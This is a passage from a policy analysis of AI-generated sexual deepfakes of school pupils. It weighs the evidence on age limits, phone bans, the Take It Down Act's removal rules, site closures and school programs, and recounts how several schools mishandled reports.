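The survey has no comparison group, so other changes over the summer could have affected the result. The children were also a few months older the second time, and older children are more likely to have accounts, so the law's effect may be slightly larger than the ten-point fall. A smaller study from the University of Newcastle in Australia offers some support for this. It followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17, including some the law does not cover. Daily social media use rose among those over 16, but stayed level at ages 12 and 13 and dipped at 14 and 15, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s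 shows limited early impact* (2026). However, more than 85% of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms. Depending on the platform, 9% to 29% of the adolescents were using someone else's account, and about 15% to 19% were using a fake one.

An effective minimum age could reduce deepfakes by limiting how many photos of younger pupils are online and how many pupils see videos and advertisements for nudify tools. The Westfield case involved Instagram and Snapchat, both on Australia's list. But anyone with a phone can photograph a classmate, and many high-school pupils are 16 or older. The Australian rule does not cover messaging apps such as WhatsApp, and private group chats are one of the main places where teenagers share AI-generated sexual content. eSafety found that children were using messaging apps and online games more often three months after the law began. Girls used messaging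 more, although they used social media as often as before.

The survey also found a side effect, a rise from 23.3% to 33.3% in the share of parents who did not know that their child had used social media in the past four weeks. Thorn warns that children may not ask for help if they get into trouble somewhere they weren't supposed to be. A 14-year-old who finds a fake nude of herself on Snapchat needs to already know from her school that nobody will punish her for having the app.

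Australia's results after three months are better evidence of weak enforcement than of what a well-enforced minimum age could do. eSafety was still investigating five platforms, and EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026) reported that legal challenges to the rule were due to be heard in November 2026. The British government plans a similar restriction from spring 2027. Some platforms would prefer to infer users' ages from their online activity, but Ofcom's *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026) rejects this method for enforcing a minimum age, because a child has to use the service for some time before the software can estimate their age.

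### School phone bans

A phone ban is the only one of these measures that a school can impose by itself. Some schools tell pupils to keep phones switched off in their bags. Stricter ones collect them in the morning or have pupils lock them in pouches. The main weaknesses are that pupils can hand in an old phone and keep their real one, and that they can still use the school's own laptops.

Two studies with comparison groups have measured how bullying changes when schools ban phones. The economist Sara Abrahamsson compared Norwegian middle schools that banned smartphones in different years and found that bullying fell among both girls and boys after a ban. Pilar Beneito and Óscar Vicente-Chirivella found that bullying among teenagers fell in Galicia and Castilla-La Mancha, two Spanish regions that banned phones in schools in 2015, compared with other regions. Neither study was a randomized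 trial, and schools or regions that ban phones may also be tightening discipline in other ways. Both studies cover a period before nudify tools became common, so they can't show whether a ban reduces deepfakes.

Timing is a reason to expect less from school phone bans. A school that meets for seven hours on 180 days a year has its pupils for about a fifth of their waking hours. A 14-year-old in Ofcom's study who visited 21 porn sites hardly used the internet during the school day and searched after six in the evening. A boy who wants to make a fake nude can also do it in the evening.

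A phone ban can stop a boy from passing around an AI-generated image of a girl at lunch. It also makes it harder to photograph a classmate in a corridor or film her reaction once an image is out. For the victim, school could then be the one place where nobody looks at the image in front of her. But the group chat resumes when school ends, and she may have no phone during the day to see what people are posting or to ask a platform to remove it. A school with a ban should let victims use a phone in the office to do this.

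## What removing images and closing sites achieves

Since May 2026, platforms in the United States have had to remove intimate images, including sexual deepfakes, within 48 hours of a valid request, but there are no public figures on how often they meet that deadline. There is better evidence on closing sites. After MrDeepFakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, closed in May 2025, activity in the deepfake sections of three other forums rose above the expected level, although much of that rise probably had other causes. Neither measure does much in the first hours after a boy shares an image with his classmates.

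### What the Take It Down Act requires

The U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) has a criminal part and a part about platforms. The criminal part took effect when the president signed the act on May 19, 2025. It punishes people who knowingly publish intimate images of others online, whether the images are real or what the act calls digital forgeries. A forgery counts only if a reasonable person could not tell it from a real image, so the act does not cover obviously crude fakes. The maximum prison term is two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor.

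In one respect, prosecutors have to prove more when the victim is a child. If the victim is an adult, they need only show that publishing the forgery without consent caused harm, even if the publisher intended none. When the victim is a minor, they must prove that the publisher intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the victim, or to arouse someone. A boy who posted a classmate's fake nude as a joke could deny any such intent, though a joke at her expense is hard to separate from humiliation. This offense excludes the most explicit images of minors because older, harsher laws on child sexual abuse material cover them. Federal prosecutors rarely charge minors, so state law and school discipline will matter more in most school cases.

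The second part of the act took effect a year later, on May 19, 2026. It covers websites and apps that serve the public and mainly host their users' content, as well as sites that regularly publish nonconsensual intimate images. Email and internet providers are exempt. A platform must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove "known identical copies". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces this duty and can seek up to $53,088 per violation.

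| What happens | What the act does about it |
|---|---|
| A boy makes an image and keeps it | Nothing |
| He threatens to publish it, to frighten or coerce the victim | Up to 30 months in prison if she is a minor |
| He publishes it | Up to three years in prison if she is a minor and prosecutors can prove his intent |
| The platform leaves it up after a valid request | A possible penalty from the FTC after 48 hours |
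| Someone uploads the same file again | The platform must make reasonable efforts to remove it, if it knows of the copy |
| The boy makes a new image from the same photo | The victim has to send another request |

A valid request must be in writing and signed. It must include enough information for the platform to find the image, a short statement that the victim believes in good faith that the image is nonconsensual, and contact details. Only the victim or someone she has authorized, such as a parent, can send one. A bystander who reports the image does not start the 48-hour clock, but he can give the victim the link and account name her request needs. That help matters most in private group chats, because a victim can't tell a platform where to find an image in a chat she has never seen.

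The 48 hours also start only when the platform receives the request. Suppose a boy posts an image on Friday evening, and the girl hears about it on Sunday evening and sends a request immediately. If the platform takes the full 48 hours, the image comes down on Tuesday evening, four days after he posted it. If half of the people who would eventually see the image see it on the first day, and half of the remaining people see it on each day after that, 15 out of 16 have seen it before it comes down. If she had known at once and the platform had acted within a day, at least half would never have seen it.

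The halving is a made-up example, and a picture in a busy group chat may reach nearly everyone within an hour. But for any pattern like this, finding out sooner helps the victim as much as removing the image faster. Late removal still helps, because an image left up can resurface months later.

### How platforms recognize an image they have removed

Platforms find copies of an image by hashing, which reduces a picture to a short string of digits called a hash or digital fingerprint. In a simple version, software shrinks the picture to a grid of 64 gray squares, then writes a 1 for every square lighter than the average and a 0 for every darker one. Resizing the picture or saving it again changes only a few of the 64 digits, while an unrelated picture differs in about half of them.

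When the platform removes an image, it keeps the fingerprint. It then blocks any new upload whose fingerprint differs from a stored one by fewer than a set number of digits. If that number is too low, a copy with a caption across it gets through, and if it is too high, the software blocks innocent pictures. Large companies' systems are more elaborate but involve the same trade-off.

Companies can share a list of image fingerprints without sharing the images themselves. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children runs a free service, also called Take It Down, that relies on this. A young person's phone calculates the fingerprint and sends only that to participating platforms. This requires a copy of the image, which the victim of a fake often doesn't have.

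The act does not mention fingerprints, and a platform that removed only exact copies might satisfy it. The FTC has advised companies to use hashing to keep removed images from reappearing, according to the National Law Review. Some companies already did. Meta's head of women's safety told Indicator that the company was the first to use the technique to find copies of known intimate images of adults and stop people from sharing them again.

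Fingerprint matching works well against people who repost an image but poorly against the person who made it, because putting the same photo through a nudify tool again produces a slightly different picture with a different fingerprint. Matching also can't work on sites that don't check the list of fingerprints or in encrypted chats, where the company can't see what users send.

### What has happened since May 2026

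By the deadline, nearly all the large platforms had a way to request removal. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* checked 16 apps and platforms three times between May 12 and May 19 and found some kind of reporting form at all of them except Apple. The forms varied in quality. On Bluesky, only people with an account could report an image, and Snapchat, the app the Westfield boy used, had no option for deepfakes in its in-app form. Indicator also cites a review by a Cornell Tech student, who found that advertisements for paid removal services can push the official forms down in search results. A school can spare a victim that search by keeping a list of direct links to the forms.

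A platform can have a reporting form and still not act on reports. The best evidence on this comes from before the duty began. *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026) describes an experiment in which Qiwei Li and other University of Michigan researchers uploaded 50 AI-generated nudes of fictional people to X, then reported all of them while posing as the people shown. Within 25 hours, X removed all 25 images reported as copyright violations. The other 25, reported under X's own policy against nonconsensual nudity, were all still up three weeks later.

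Li concludes that X responds to legal pressure and not to its own policies. Chance can't explain a result of 25 to 0, so the conclusion seems right for X at that time. This is encouraging for the Take It Down Act, which gives victims a legal claim to removal even if they don't own the photo. However, a copyright owner can sue a platform that ignores a claim, while the act gives victims no such right, so legal pressure under the act depends on enforcement by the FTC.

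The FTC has relied mostly on warnings. On May 11 it wrote to the major platforms about their new obligations. It then opened a complaint website, and FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) suggests giving each removal request a tracking number. It has also sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudify tools, because they seemed to have no process for removal requests. In September it asked the public to report platforms that miss the deadline, in FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). By early December it did not appear to have fined any platform under the act or published the number of complaints.

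Platforms don't have to publish figures on removal requests either. On the day the duty began, Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* urged them to include these requests in their transparency reports, the regular reports on what they remove. Unless they do, outsiders can't calculate the share of requests that platforms meet on time. A regulator adopting its own version of this law could easily fix this by requiring platforms to report three numbers: requests received, images removed within 48 hours, and requests refused.

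Refusals matter because the act could also lead platforms to remove too much. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Indicator that the short deadline, the large fines and the immunity for mistaken removals all push platforms to delete content before checking the request. She worries about people using requests against trans people, sex workers whose images are consensual, and political speech. The act sets no penalty for a false request. These are good reasons for an appeals process, but they matter little in a typical school case, where nobody has a legitimate interest in keeping the picture up. Li's other criticism applies fully to schools, because the victim still has to search for the images, document them, report them, and start again when they appear on another site.

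The first person convicted under the act was James Strahler, an Ohio man in his late thirties. He used dozens of AI platforms and more than 100 web-based models to make more than 700 illicit images, according to Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026), and posted them to a site for child sexual abuse material. He was sentenced to 15 years, according to 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, though the act's maximum for a single offense is three years. He had also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child abuse, and those charges probably account for most of the sentence. His case is weak evidence of how courts would treat a pupil who posted one image.

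In June 2026, the Justice Department also seized websites that had published deepfake nudes of famous women (TechSpot, *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*, 2026). Whether a seizure reduces the abuse depends on what the site's users do next.

### The vote in Congress and the end of MrDeepFakes

Two events in spring 2025 made it possible to study that question. The House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act on April 28, and the president had already said he would sign it. MrDeepFakes closed on May 5, and its operators said a "critical service provider" had permanently ended its service. Nobody has confirmed that the vote caused the closure.

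In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025) counted weekly posts on three other forums from November 2024 to September 2025. They don't name two of the forums, to avoid sending them visitors. Website A is a large forum with a section for AI fakes, mostly of well-known adults. Website B is an image site where users label their own posts. The third is 4chan's "Adult Requests" board, where anonymous users ask strangers for sexual images.

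Comparing posts before and after the vote would not be enough, because a forum might have grown anyway. The researchers needed an estimate of what would have happened without the vote and the closure. They used a method called synthetic control, which builds that estimate from similar activity that the events should not have affected. Here that was other kinds of pornography on the same forums. With invented numbers, it works like this:

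1. Before the vote, the deepfake section gets 130 posts a week. Two ordinary sections get 100 and 200.
2. The researchers look for the mix of ordinary sections that best matches the deepfake section. In this case it is 70% of the first and 30% of the second, since 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 200 = 130. The real calculation matches the whole run of weeks before the vote.
3. They keep the mix fixed afterward. If the ordinary sections grow to 110 and 220 posts, the expected number for the deepfake section is 0.7 × 110 + 0.3 × 220 = 143.
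4. They subtract the expected number from the actual one. If the deepfake section gets 180 posts, the gap is 37 a week.
5. To check whether chance could produce such a gap, they repeat the process for each ordinary section, pretending that the vote was aimed at it. They compare how far each section strays from its estimate after the vote with how far it strayed before.

If the deepfake section deviates the most of 27 sections, the p-value is 1/27, or 0.037. The number of sections therefore limits how strong the evidence can be. The researchers could compare only ten boards on 4chan, including the requests board, so the lowest possible p-value was 0.100.

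The weekly averages below are the total posts in each section divided by the 48 weeks of the study, so they include the weeks after the vote.

| Forum and section | Average posts per week | Gap from the expected level, posts per week | p-value | Lowest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | About 1,570 | 737 more | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | About 920 | 103 more | 0.020 | 0.020 |
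| Website B, "Fakes" | About 220 | 17 more | 0.535 | 0.023 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | About 490 | 65 fewer | 0.167 | 0.021 |
| 4chan, "Adult Requests" | About 10,300 | 3,294 more | 0.100 | 0.100 |

Website A also had 111 more newly active contributors a week than expected, and the AI section of Website B had 11 more. The researchers counted contributors as newly active if they had not posted in the previous two months. On 4chan, where users are anonymous, they read a random sample of 1,000 opening posts from the requests board and found that 86.1% asked for a sexual deepfake. The targets were often girlfriends, wives, coworkers and classmates.

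### Whether the users moved

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the vote and the closure mainly moved activity to other sites instead of suppressing it. Their claim that activity was not suppressed is well supported. If the two events had scared off a large share of these users, posts would have fallen below the expected level, but in the three busiest sections they rose.

It is less clear that the extra activity came from MrDeepFakes. Its users made 48,734 posts containing media in about seven years, or roughly 130 a week, while Website A alone gained 737 a week. An increase more than five times the closed site's average is hard to explain by people moving, although MrDeepFakes may have been much busier in its last year than on average, and some people who had only watched there may have begun to post elsewhere.

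A likelier explanation for much of the rise is that AI tools became better and easier to use throughout 2025. Better tools would increase posts in the AI sections but not in the ordinary sections used for comparison, so synthetic control can't separate their effect from that of the vote.

The timing and the null results support the same conclusion. On Website A, the number of posts began to differ from the expected level in mid-March, about six weeks before the vote. The researchers suggest that users anticipated the law, or that a British deadline played a part, since sites had to assess their risk of hosting illegal content by March 16. When they moved the start of the analysis to that date, the gap was similar, at 763 posts a week, and they could not tell which event was responsible. On Website B, posts in the AI section fell slightly until mid-June, then rose sharply.

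Website B's "Fakes" and "Celebrities" sections did not grow significantly, although MrDeepFakes was best known for fakes of celebrities and its users might have posted there. This is only weak evidence, because users choose the labels themselves and may have avoided those two.

The 4chan result is numerically the largest, but it is the weakest evidence. An incident took the forum offline from April 14 to April 25. It came back three days before the vote, so some of what followed may reflect users returning. The researchers mark the result as significant because it reached the lowest possible p-value, but that value is 0.1, which does not meet the usual standard of 0.05.

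More requests also don't necessarily mean more images. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) used software to classify 282,154 comments from a different 4chan board between June and November 2025. Of 17,702 requests for an image, 62, or about 0.4%, got one in reply. The share may be higher on the requests board, since some of its threads contain dozens of pictures. Even so, a rise of 3,294 posts could mean many more people asking and only a few more victims.

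Most importantly, the study tests the effects of a new law's passage and a site's closure, not of enforcement. Its data end in September 2025, nearly eight months before the law required platforms to remove anything. Publishing a sexual deepfake had been a federal crime for only about the last four months of the study, and nobody had yet been convicted under the act. In October 2025, a 4chan user quoted by Medeiros and colleagues asked whether the new law had led to any arrests, and another answered that it had not.

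The 48-hour removal rule would probably make much difference at only one of the three forums, Website B, which has generally complied with removal requests and keeps a list of more than 700 sites, models and publishers whose material it won't host. Website A does not appear to honor removal requests at all, and it appears from its records to use infrastructure associated with Belize. 4chan explains how to request removal, but its posts disappear within days, often before anyone could act on a request.

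### Sex advertising and Reddit

Other attempts to close sites have had different results. In 2018, two weeks after Congress passed a pair of laws against online sex trafficking, two large sex advertising sites shut down. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro summarize a 2022 study by Zeng, Danaher and Smith, who found no apparent effect on prostitution arrests or violence against women. Within months, advertisements and visitors increased significantly on foreign sites beyond the reach of American law.

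Reddit's bans of whole communities did better, at least on Reddit. In 2015 the company closed several forums for harassing people, including one that mocked fat people. Chandrasekharan and colleagues reported in 2017 that more members than expected stopped using Reddit, and that those who stayed cut their hate speech by at least 80%. The communities they moved to on Reddit did not become more hateful. The researchers could not track people who left for other websites. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues later followed two communities to their new sites, one of Donald Trump's supporters and one of men who blame women for their lack of sexual partners. Both posted less and attracted fewer newcomers there, although one became more hostile.

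The two cases differ in how much people had at stake. Sellers of sex needed the advertisements to earn a living, and their customers were willing to look for them, so using a foreign site was worth the effort. Many members of a Reddit community had joined because they already used Reddit. When the community closed, they could keep using the rest of Reddit, and following the most committed members to an unfamiliar website took effort.

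Some deepfake users have responded to bans by moving elsewhere. MrDeepFakes opened a week after Reddit banned its main deepfake community, which gave the most committed users a reason to build their own site. When Civitai, a site where people share adaptations of AI models, banned adaptations that reproduce real people, the 4chan users whom Medeiros and colleagues studied turned to private copies and file-sharing services.

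But less committed users are easier to discourage. On Reddit, many people who promoted nudify tools did it for free credits. In October 2025 the most heavily promoted tool changed its terms so that it could end its rewards and cancel users' credits. Mentions of the tool then fell sharply, and most of the remaining ones were complaints about lost credits. Some users switched to competing tools, and the researchers counted mentions rather than images, so it is unclear whether the change protected anyone.

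A boy who shares a fake nude of a classmate probably has more in common with the casual Reddit user than with the people who run deepfake forums. He wants his friends to see the picture, and few of them would join an obscure foreign forum to look at it. So removing it from Snapchat or Instagram could cut its spread within the school, even if copies survive elsewhere online. A copy on a foreign forum still seriously harms the girl, because strangers can find it and an employer may see it years later.

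Schools should expect harassment to move from one chat to another. If a platform deletes the image or closes the group, the boy who shared it can start a new group in a different app the same evening and add the same friends. This takes him a few minutes, but it gives each friend another chance to refuse to join. No study has measured how often this happens.

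## Choosing a mix

School programs and tool restrictions are hard to compare because researchers count different things. Trials of school programs count children who bully, while studies of restrictions count visits, posts and downloads, mostly by adults. A simple model can put both on the same scale by estimating how many pupils make sexual deepfakes. In a school of 1,000 pupils where 80 make them, a moderately effective program and moderately effective restrictions would together reduce that number to about 52. More optimistic or pessimistic assumptions give results from 30 to 74. Most of that range exists because nobody has measured what share of pupils find another tool when theirs disappears.

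### Why the results can't be ranked as they stand

After xAI restricted Grok, public requests to alter photos of women fell by roughly 97%, from more than 15,000 a day to about 500. Programs against cyberbullying reduce the number of perpetrators by about a quarter. These percentages can't be compared directly, because the first measures requests and the second measures people.

Studies of tool restrictions cover the relevant behavior, but mostly among people other than pupils. A count of requests doesn't show how many people made them, since one man can send Grok 50, and it misses anyone who moved to another tool. School trials survey the pupils themselves, so they still count a boy who harasses someone through a different app. But these trials measured ordinary bullying, mostly before nudify tools became common.

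### A model that joins them

Three numbers are enough for a rough model. Let *a* be the share of would-be makers whom a school program dissuades. Let *r* be the share of the remaining makers who rely on tools that the restrictions block, and *s* the share of those blocked makers who switch to another tool. The share of makers left is then

(1 − a) × (1 − r × (1 − s))

In the middle case, a is 0.10, r is 0.7 and s is 0.6. For a school with 80 makers, the calculation goes like this:

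1. The program dissuades 10% of the 80, which leaves 72.
2. Of those 72, 70% relied on a tool that the restrictions block. That is about 50 pupils, and the other 22 carry on as before.
3. Of the 50, 60% find another tool. That is about 30 pupils, and the other 20 give up.
4. The school has 22 + 30 = 52 makers left.

The program alone would have prevented eight cases, and the restrictions alone 22. Together they would have prevented 28 rather than 30, because two pupils would have been stopped by either one.

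| Input | Low | Middle | High | Measured or assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makers per 1,000 pupils at the start | 80 | 80 | 80 | Measured by Common Sense Media, with a broad question |
| a, dissuaded by the program | 0 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.26 measured for cyberbullying, but its use for deepfakes is assumed; 0 and 0.10 assumed |
| r, relying on blocked tools | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | Share using app stores measured among 24 young makers; complete removal of the apps assumed |
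| s, switching to another tool | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | Assumed |
| Makers left | 74 | 52 | 30 | Calculated |

The high value of a is the full pooled effect of cyberbullying programs. The middle value is slightly below 13%, which is half of that effect, because a district's schools may deliver a program less well than schools in a trial. The low value is zero, for the case where the program changes only what pupils write on questionnaires. The effect could even be negative. Pfefferkorn (2025) warns in *Addressing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that lessons might backfire by alerting some pupils to the apps, although nobody has shown that this happens.

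The value of r assumes that Apple and Google remove every nudify app, which they had not done by October 2026.

A district that starts from Thorn's 20 makers per 1,000 instead of 80 would have 19 left in the low case, 13 in the middle and 8 in the high. The percentages of cases prevented stay the same, at 7%, 35% and 62%. They are more useful than the counts, which include past cases.

### Which input matters most

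Changing one input at a time, and keeping the others at their middle values, shows where better information would help.

| Input changed | Range | Makers left | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, dissuaded by the program | 0 to 0.26 | 58 to 43 | 15 |
| r, relying on blocked tools | 0.5 to 0.85 | 58 to 48 | 10 |
| s, switching to another tool | 0.9 to 0.3 | 67 to 37 | 30 |

The share of blocked pupils who switch to another tool matters most, largely because so little is known about it. If the program dissuades another 10% of makers, the school has about six fewer makers, and if another 10% of blocked pupils give up instead of switching, it has about five fewer. But a program is unlikely to dissuade much more than a quarter of makers, while the share who switch could be almost anything.

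The nearest thing to a measurement of s comes from American adults who lost access to Pornhub and kept up 80% of the affected viewing through a VPN or another site. With s at 0.8, the middle case leaves 62 makers instead of 52. A boy who wants one picture for a joke is probably less persistent than someone with a porn habit, so 0.8 may be too high for him. Regulars on deepfake forums may be more persistent than either, since posting on other forums did not fall after MrDeepFakes closed. A cautious planner would use the estimate of 62 makers.

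Restrictions can look worthwhile even when most people get around them. If they block the tools of 70% of makers and one in seven of those pupils gives up, they match a program that dissuades 10% (0.7 × 1/7 = 0.10). Among the porn viewers, about one hour in five disappeared. If the same share of blocked makers gave up, removing the apps would prevent 14% of cases. But if the stores removed only enough apps to affect half as many makers, restrictions would prevent 7%, less than the program.

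The model treats the two kinds of measure as independent, which they probably aren't. A pupil who loses his app may ask a friend for a login, and a friend who has had a good lesson may refuse. If that lowered s from 0.6 to 0.5, another five pupils would give up, compared with the program's direct effect of eight in the middle case. Schools could easily add a lesson exercise in which pupils practice what to say when someone asks to borrow an account.

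### Who can do what

| Who | What they control | Cost | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| School | Its response to reports, lessons, phone rules, the photos it publishes | Staff time, plus 1,500 pupil-hours per 1,000 pupils for two lessons | Weeks for a response plan, months for lessons |
| District | Shared policies, staff training, the purchase of programs | For KiVa in Britain, about £21 per pupil in the first year and £2 in later years | Months to a full school year |
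| Platforms, app stores and AI companies | Apps, advertisements, search results, refusals, removal of images | Moderation staff and some lost sales; no public figures | Days or weeks once the company decides to act |
| Legislatures and regulators | Bans on tools, removal deadlines, required lessons, reporting duties | Investigators and lawyers; no public figures | Usually a year or more |

Companies can act fast, but they often need outside pressure. Apple tightened its store rules three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked it for comment. Legislatures are slower even when they agree. Illinois passed its law on deepfakes in schools in July 2025 and gave schools until July 1, 2026, to update their cyberbullying policies (Banerji, 2026, *How One State's Schools Are Updating Policies to Fight AI Deepfakes*). In March 2026, about six months after a much-publicized case at a middle school,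 Louisiana's legislature was considering two bills on AI-generated sexual images of children (Curtis, 2026, *Louisiana lawmakers push bills targeting AI-generated child sexual abuse images*).

Schools have more influence over the supply side than they may realize, because they publish photos of their pupils. In a British survey, two in five head teachers had dealt with someone misusing or manipulating pupils' images or using them for blackmail, according to Lucas (2026), in *Two in five heads deal with manipulated pupil images*. Fewer than half said their photo consent process addressed AI deepfakes. A school can take individual portraits off its public website in an afternoon, though this does more against strangers than against classmates, who can take their own photos.

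A school that investigates a case often learns which tool the boy used. It can report the tool for free to the app store, the platform that advertised it and the state attorney general. Google said it had suspended the apps in its store that San Francisco's city attorney named, so a tool's name from a school case could help officials.

### Schools first or tools first

The evidence is stronger for putting school programs first. Randomized trials have found that these programs reduce how much children admit to mistreating each other, while no study has measured how many children stopped making images because an app was removed. The trials are good evidence that school programs would reduce AI-enabled harassment, but weaker evidence of how much, because they measured a different behavior.

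A program also prepares pupils for tools that don't exist yet, but only for as long as the school keeps repeating the lessons.

The main argument for putting tool restrictions first is that removing a tool costs schools nothing and reaches everyone. Removal also doesn't depend on a 14-year-old's judgment. Several of Pfefferkorn's interviewees stressed that children can't fully foresee the consequences of their actions, and that what they do online can seem less real to them.

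Pfefferkorn adds that children may assume nudify apps are legal because they find them in app stores, search results and advertisements. If so, removing the apps also helps school programs, because it corrects this false belief and makes teachers more convincing when they say that making these images is a crime. This may not matter for many pupils, since most already know that it is illegal.

Restrictions don't have to stop everyone to be worth having, as the one-in-seven calculation shows. The usual objection is that new tools replace old ones. Pfefferkorn, quoted by the teachers' union NEA Rhode Island, compared platforms' efforts to find nudify advertisements to "a total whack a mole game". That is a fair description, but platforms cause some of the difficulty themselves. Meta, for example, kept running advertisements from advertisers that Indicator had already reported.

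Much of this disagreement disappears once it is clear who is choosing. A legislature can restrict tools and a superintendent can run school programs, so each should start with what it controls. Only a ministry or state government that could fund either has to choose between them. On the figures above, it should probably put enforcement against tools first, because removing the apps could prevent roughly 14% to 28% of cases without taking up lesson time, while a program might prevent 5% to 13%. If it doubts that regulators will get the apps removed, it should fund the school programs instead.

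A sensible order for a district is a response plan, then bystander training, then lessons on deepfakes. The response plan comes first because the other measures encourage pupils to report, and because lessons and removals are less likely to stop some offenders than others. For a school of 1,000, bystander training with Green Dot plus two lessons takes about 3,000 pupil-hours, compared with 15,000 for KiVa's lessons.

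### Impulsive and determined makers

The people Pfefferkorn interviewed said that some children who make these images think it is funny, some are bullying a classmate, and a few produce images in bulk or use them for extortion. The useful distinction for choosing measures is between a boy who would give up at the first obstacle and one who would look for a way around it.

A Pennsylvania lawsuit describes boys of the determined kind. Bot Mutiny's *Lancaster Country Day School Sued Over AI Deepfake Images of Students* (2026) summarizes the complaint, filed by 13 girls and 18 parents. It alleges that two boys made about 350 sexually explicit images of at least 59 girls, from November 2023 or earlier until at least May 2024, using photos from yearbooks, school pictures, Instagram, TikTok and FaceTime calls. According to the complaint, both boys pleaded guilty in March 2026 to 59 felony counts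 each of sexual abuse of children and to conspiracy. The court has not ruled on the claims against the school, and the filing does not include the school's response.

An invented example shows why such boys matter so much. Suppose a school of 1,000 has 20 makers, of whom 15 are impulsive and have one victim each, and five are determined and have five victims each. That gives 40 victims, the same as Thorn's latest figure of 4%. Suppose also that the program and the restrictions affect them differently:

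| | Impulsive | Determined |
|---|---|---|
| Makers at the start | 15 | 5 |
| Victims at the start | 15 | 25 |
| Dissuaded by the program | 12% | 4% |
| Switch when their tool is blocked | 50% | 90% |
| Makers left | 9 | 4 |
| Victims left | 9 | 22 |

Across all 20 makers, these values average 10% dissuaded and 60% switching, the same as in the middle case. The number of makers again falls by 35%, from 20 to 13. But the number of victims falls by only 23%, from 40 to 31, because the determined boys account for most of the remaining victims. Counting only makers can therefore make a mix look better than it is.

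Obstacles and social pressure are well suited to boys who act on impulse. Such a boy may give up on making a fake nude if the first app he looks for is missing, he sees a search warning that it is a crime, or a friend says it isn't funny. These deterrents don't have to be strong, but they have to reach him in the few minutes when he is tempted, so app removals and warnings suit him better than a long course.

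Determined boys will find another tool, so the best chance of stopping them is to discover them early. If the school in the example discovered and stopped each determined boy after his second victim, the number of victims would fall from 31 to about 18. That would spare about 13 girls, more than the nine spared by the program and the restrictions together. The figure of five victims per determined boy is made up, but if a few boys do account for most victims, early detection would still spare more girls with similar numbers.

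Nobody has measured how many young makers are of each kind, and a maker can shift from one kind to the other. A boy who makes one picture out of curiosity, gets a laugh and hears nothing from any adult has little reason to stop.

### When a pupil reports an image

Early detection depends on a pupil telling an adult and on the adult acting. According to the Pennsylvania complaint, the school received an anonymous tip in November 2023 that a student was using AI to make nudes of classmates, but neither reported it nor investigated properly. If the dates in the complaint are right, the boys continued for about six more months.

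The best-documented failure happened at Sixth Ward Middle School in Thibodaux, Louisiana. Hollingsworth and Brook (2025), in *13-year-old girl attacked a boy*, reconstructed it from interviews, records and a disciplinary hearing. At about 7 a.m. on August 26, 2025, a 13-year-old girl and two friends told a guidance counselor that boys were passing around AI-generated nudes. The accused pupils took no responsibility. The sheriff's deputy assigned to the school searched social media and found nothing, but the images were on Snapchat, where messages vanish after viewing. More girls came forward during the day. In the afternoon the 13-year-old asked to call her father and, she says, the school refused.

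The principal still doubted that the pictures existed. "Kids lie a lot," she said later at the hearing. Shortly after 2 p.m. the girl got on the school bus, where the boy she suspected was showing the images to a friend. Video from the bus showed at least half a dozen pupils passing the images around. The girl slapped the boy and hit him again. After two classmates joined in, she punched and stomped on him.

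The district sent the girl to an alternative school and moved to expel her for 89 school days. At her hearing three weeks later, the panel confirmed the expulsion. The same day, the sheriff's department charged the first of two boys with ten counts of sharing AI-generated images, and it charged the second in December. The investigation eventually found fake nudes of eight girls and two adults. The girl stopped eating properly and doing schoolwork, and started therapy for depression and anxiety. In November the school board let her return, on probation and without sports or dances.

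The superintendent said the district followed all its protocols and the public had heard a one-sided story. Federal privacy law stops the district from saying how it disciplined the boys, so the claim that the accused boy escaped punishment comes only from the girl's side. The girl did beat someone up, and no school can ignore that. But if the staff did follow the protocols, the protocols were inadequate. The district's cyberbullying curriculum dated from 2018, and its guidance on AI dealt mainly with schoolwork.

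The principal had some reason to doubt the report, because pupils do sometimes make things up, but it was a mistake to make protecting the girl depend on proof. Putting a girl and the boy she has accused on different buses for a day does little harm if the report is false, and here it would have prevented the fight. A school can do that, tell the parents and call the police before it knows who is right.

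Other schools have made different mistakes. 404 Media's *Schools Are Failing to Protect Students From Non-Consensual Deepfakes, Report Shows* describes police records about a high school, apparently Issaquah, where pupils used AI to make fake nude images of about seven classmates. Administrators did not report it to the police, who learned of it from three parents. The school had also put a staff member who was herself a victim in charge of its investigation.

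Responses like these probably also discourage other pupils from reporting, which undermines any bystander training the school provides.

### What staff know and what a policy needs

Few teachers surveyed by the Center for Democracy and Technology in the summer of 2024 had been trained to respond to sexual deepfakes of pupils. Laird and colleagues found that 13% had training on whom to tell if a pupil receives or sees a sexual deepfake of another pupil, 16% on protecting the victim's privacy, and 9% on talking to the families. In a separate survey that September, more than half of over 1,100 teachers, principals and district leaders reported poor training or none on deepfakes, according to Education Week (2024).

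Training still seems to lag behind the risk. *Fake AI Images Are Targeting Students and Teachers. Schools Aren't Prepared* (Banerji, November 2026) reported that a new survey by the same publication's research center again found that many educators were not well versed in the risk.

Schools tend to act after their first case. Among teachers who had heard of a sexual deepfake at their school, 54% said the school had shared its policies on the subject with them, compared with 25% of other teachers. Some of that gap may arise because teachers who follow the issue notice both the incident and the policy. But several people Pfefferkorn interviewed also said that schools often teach about online exploitation only after something has happened.

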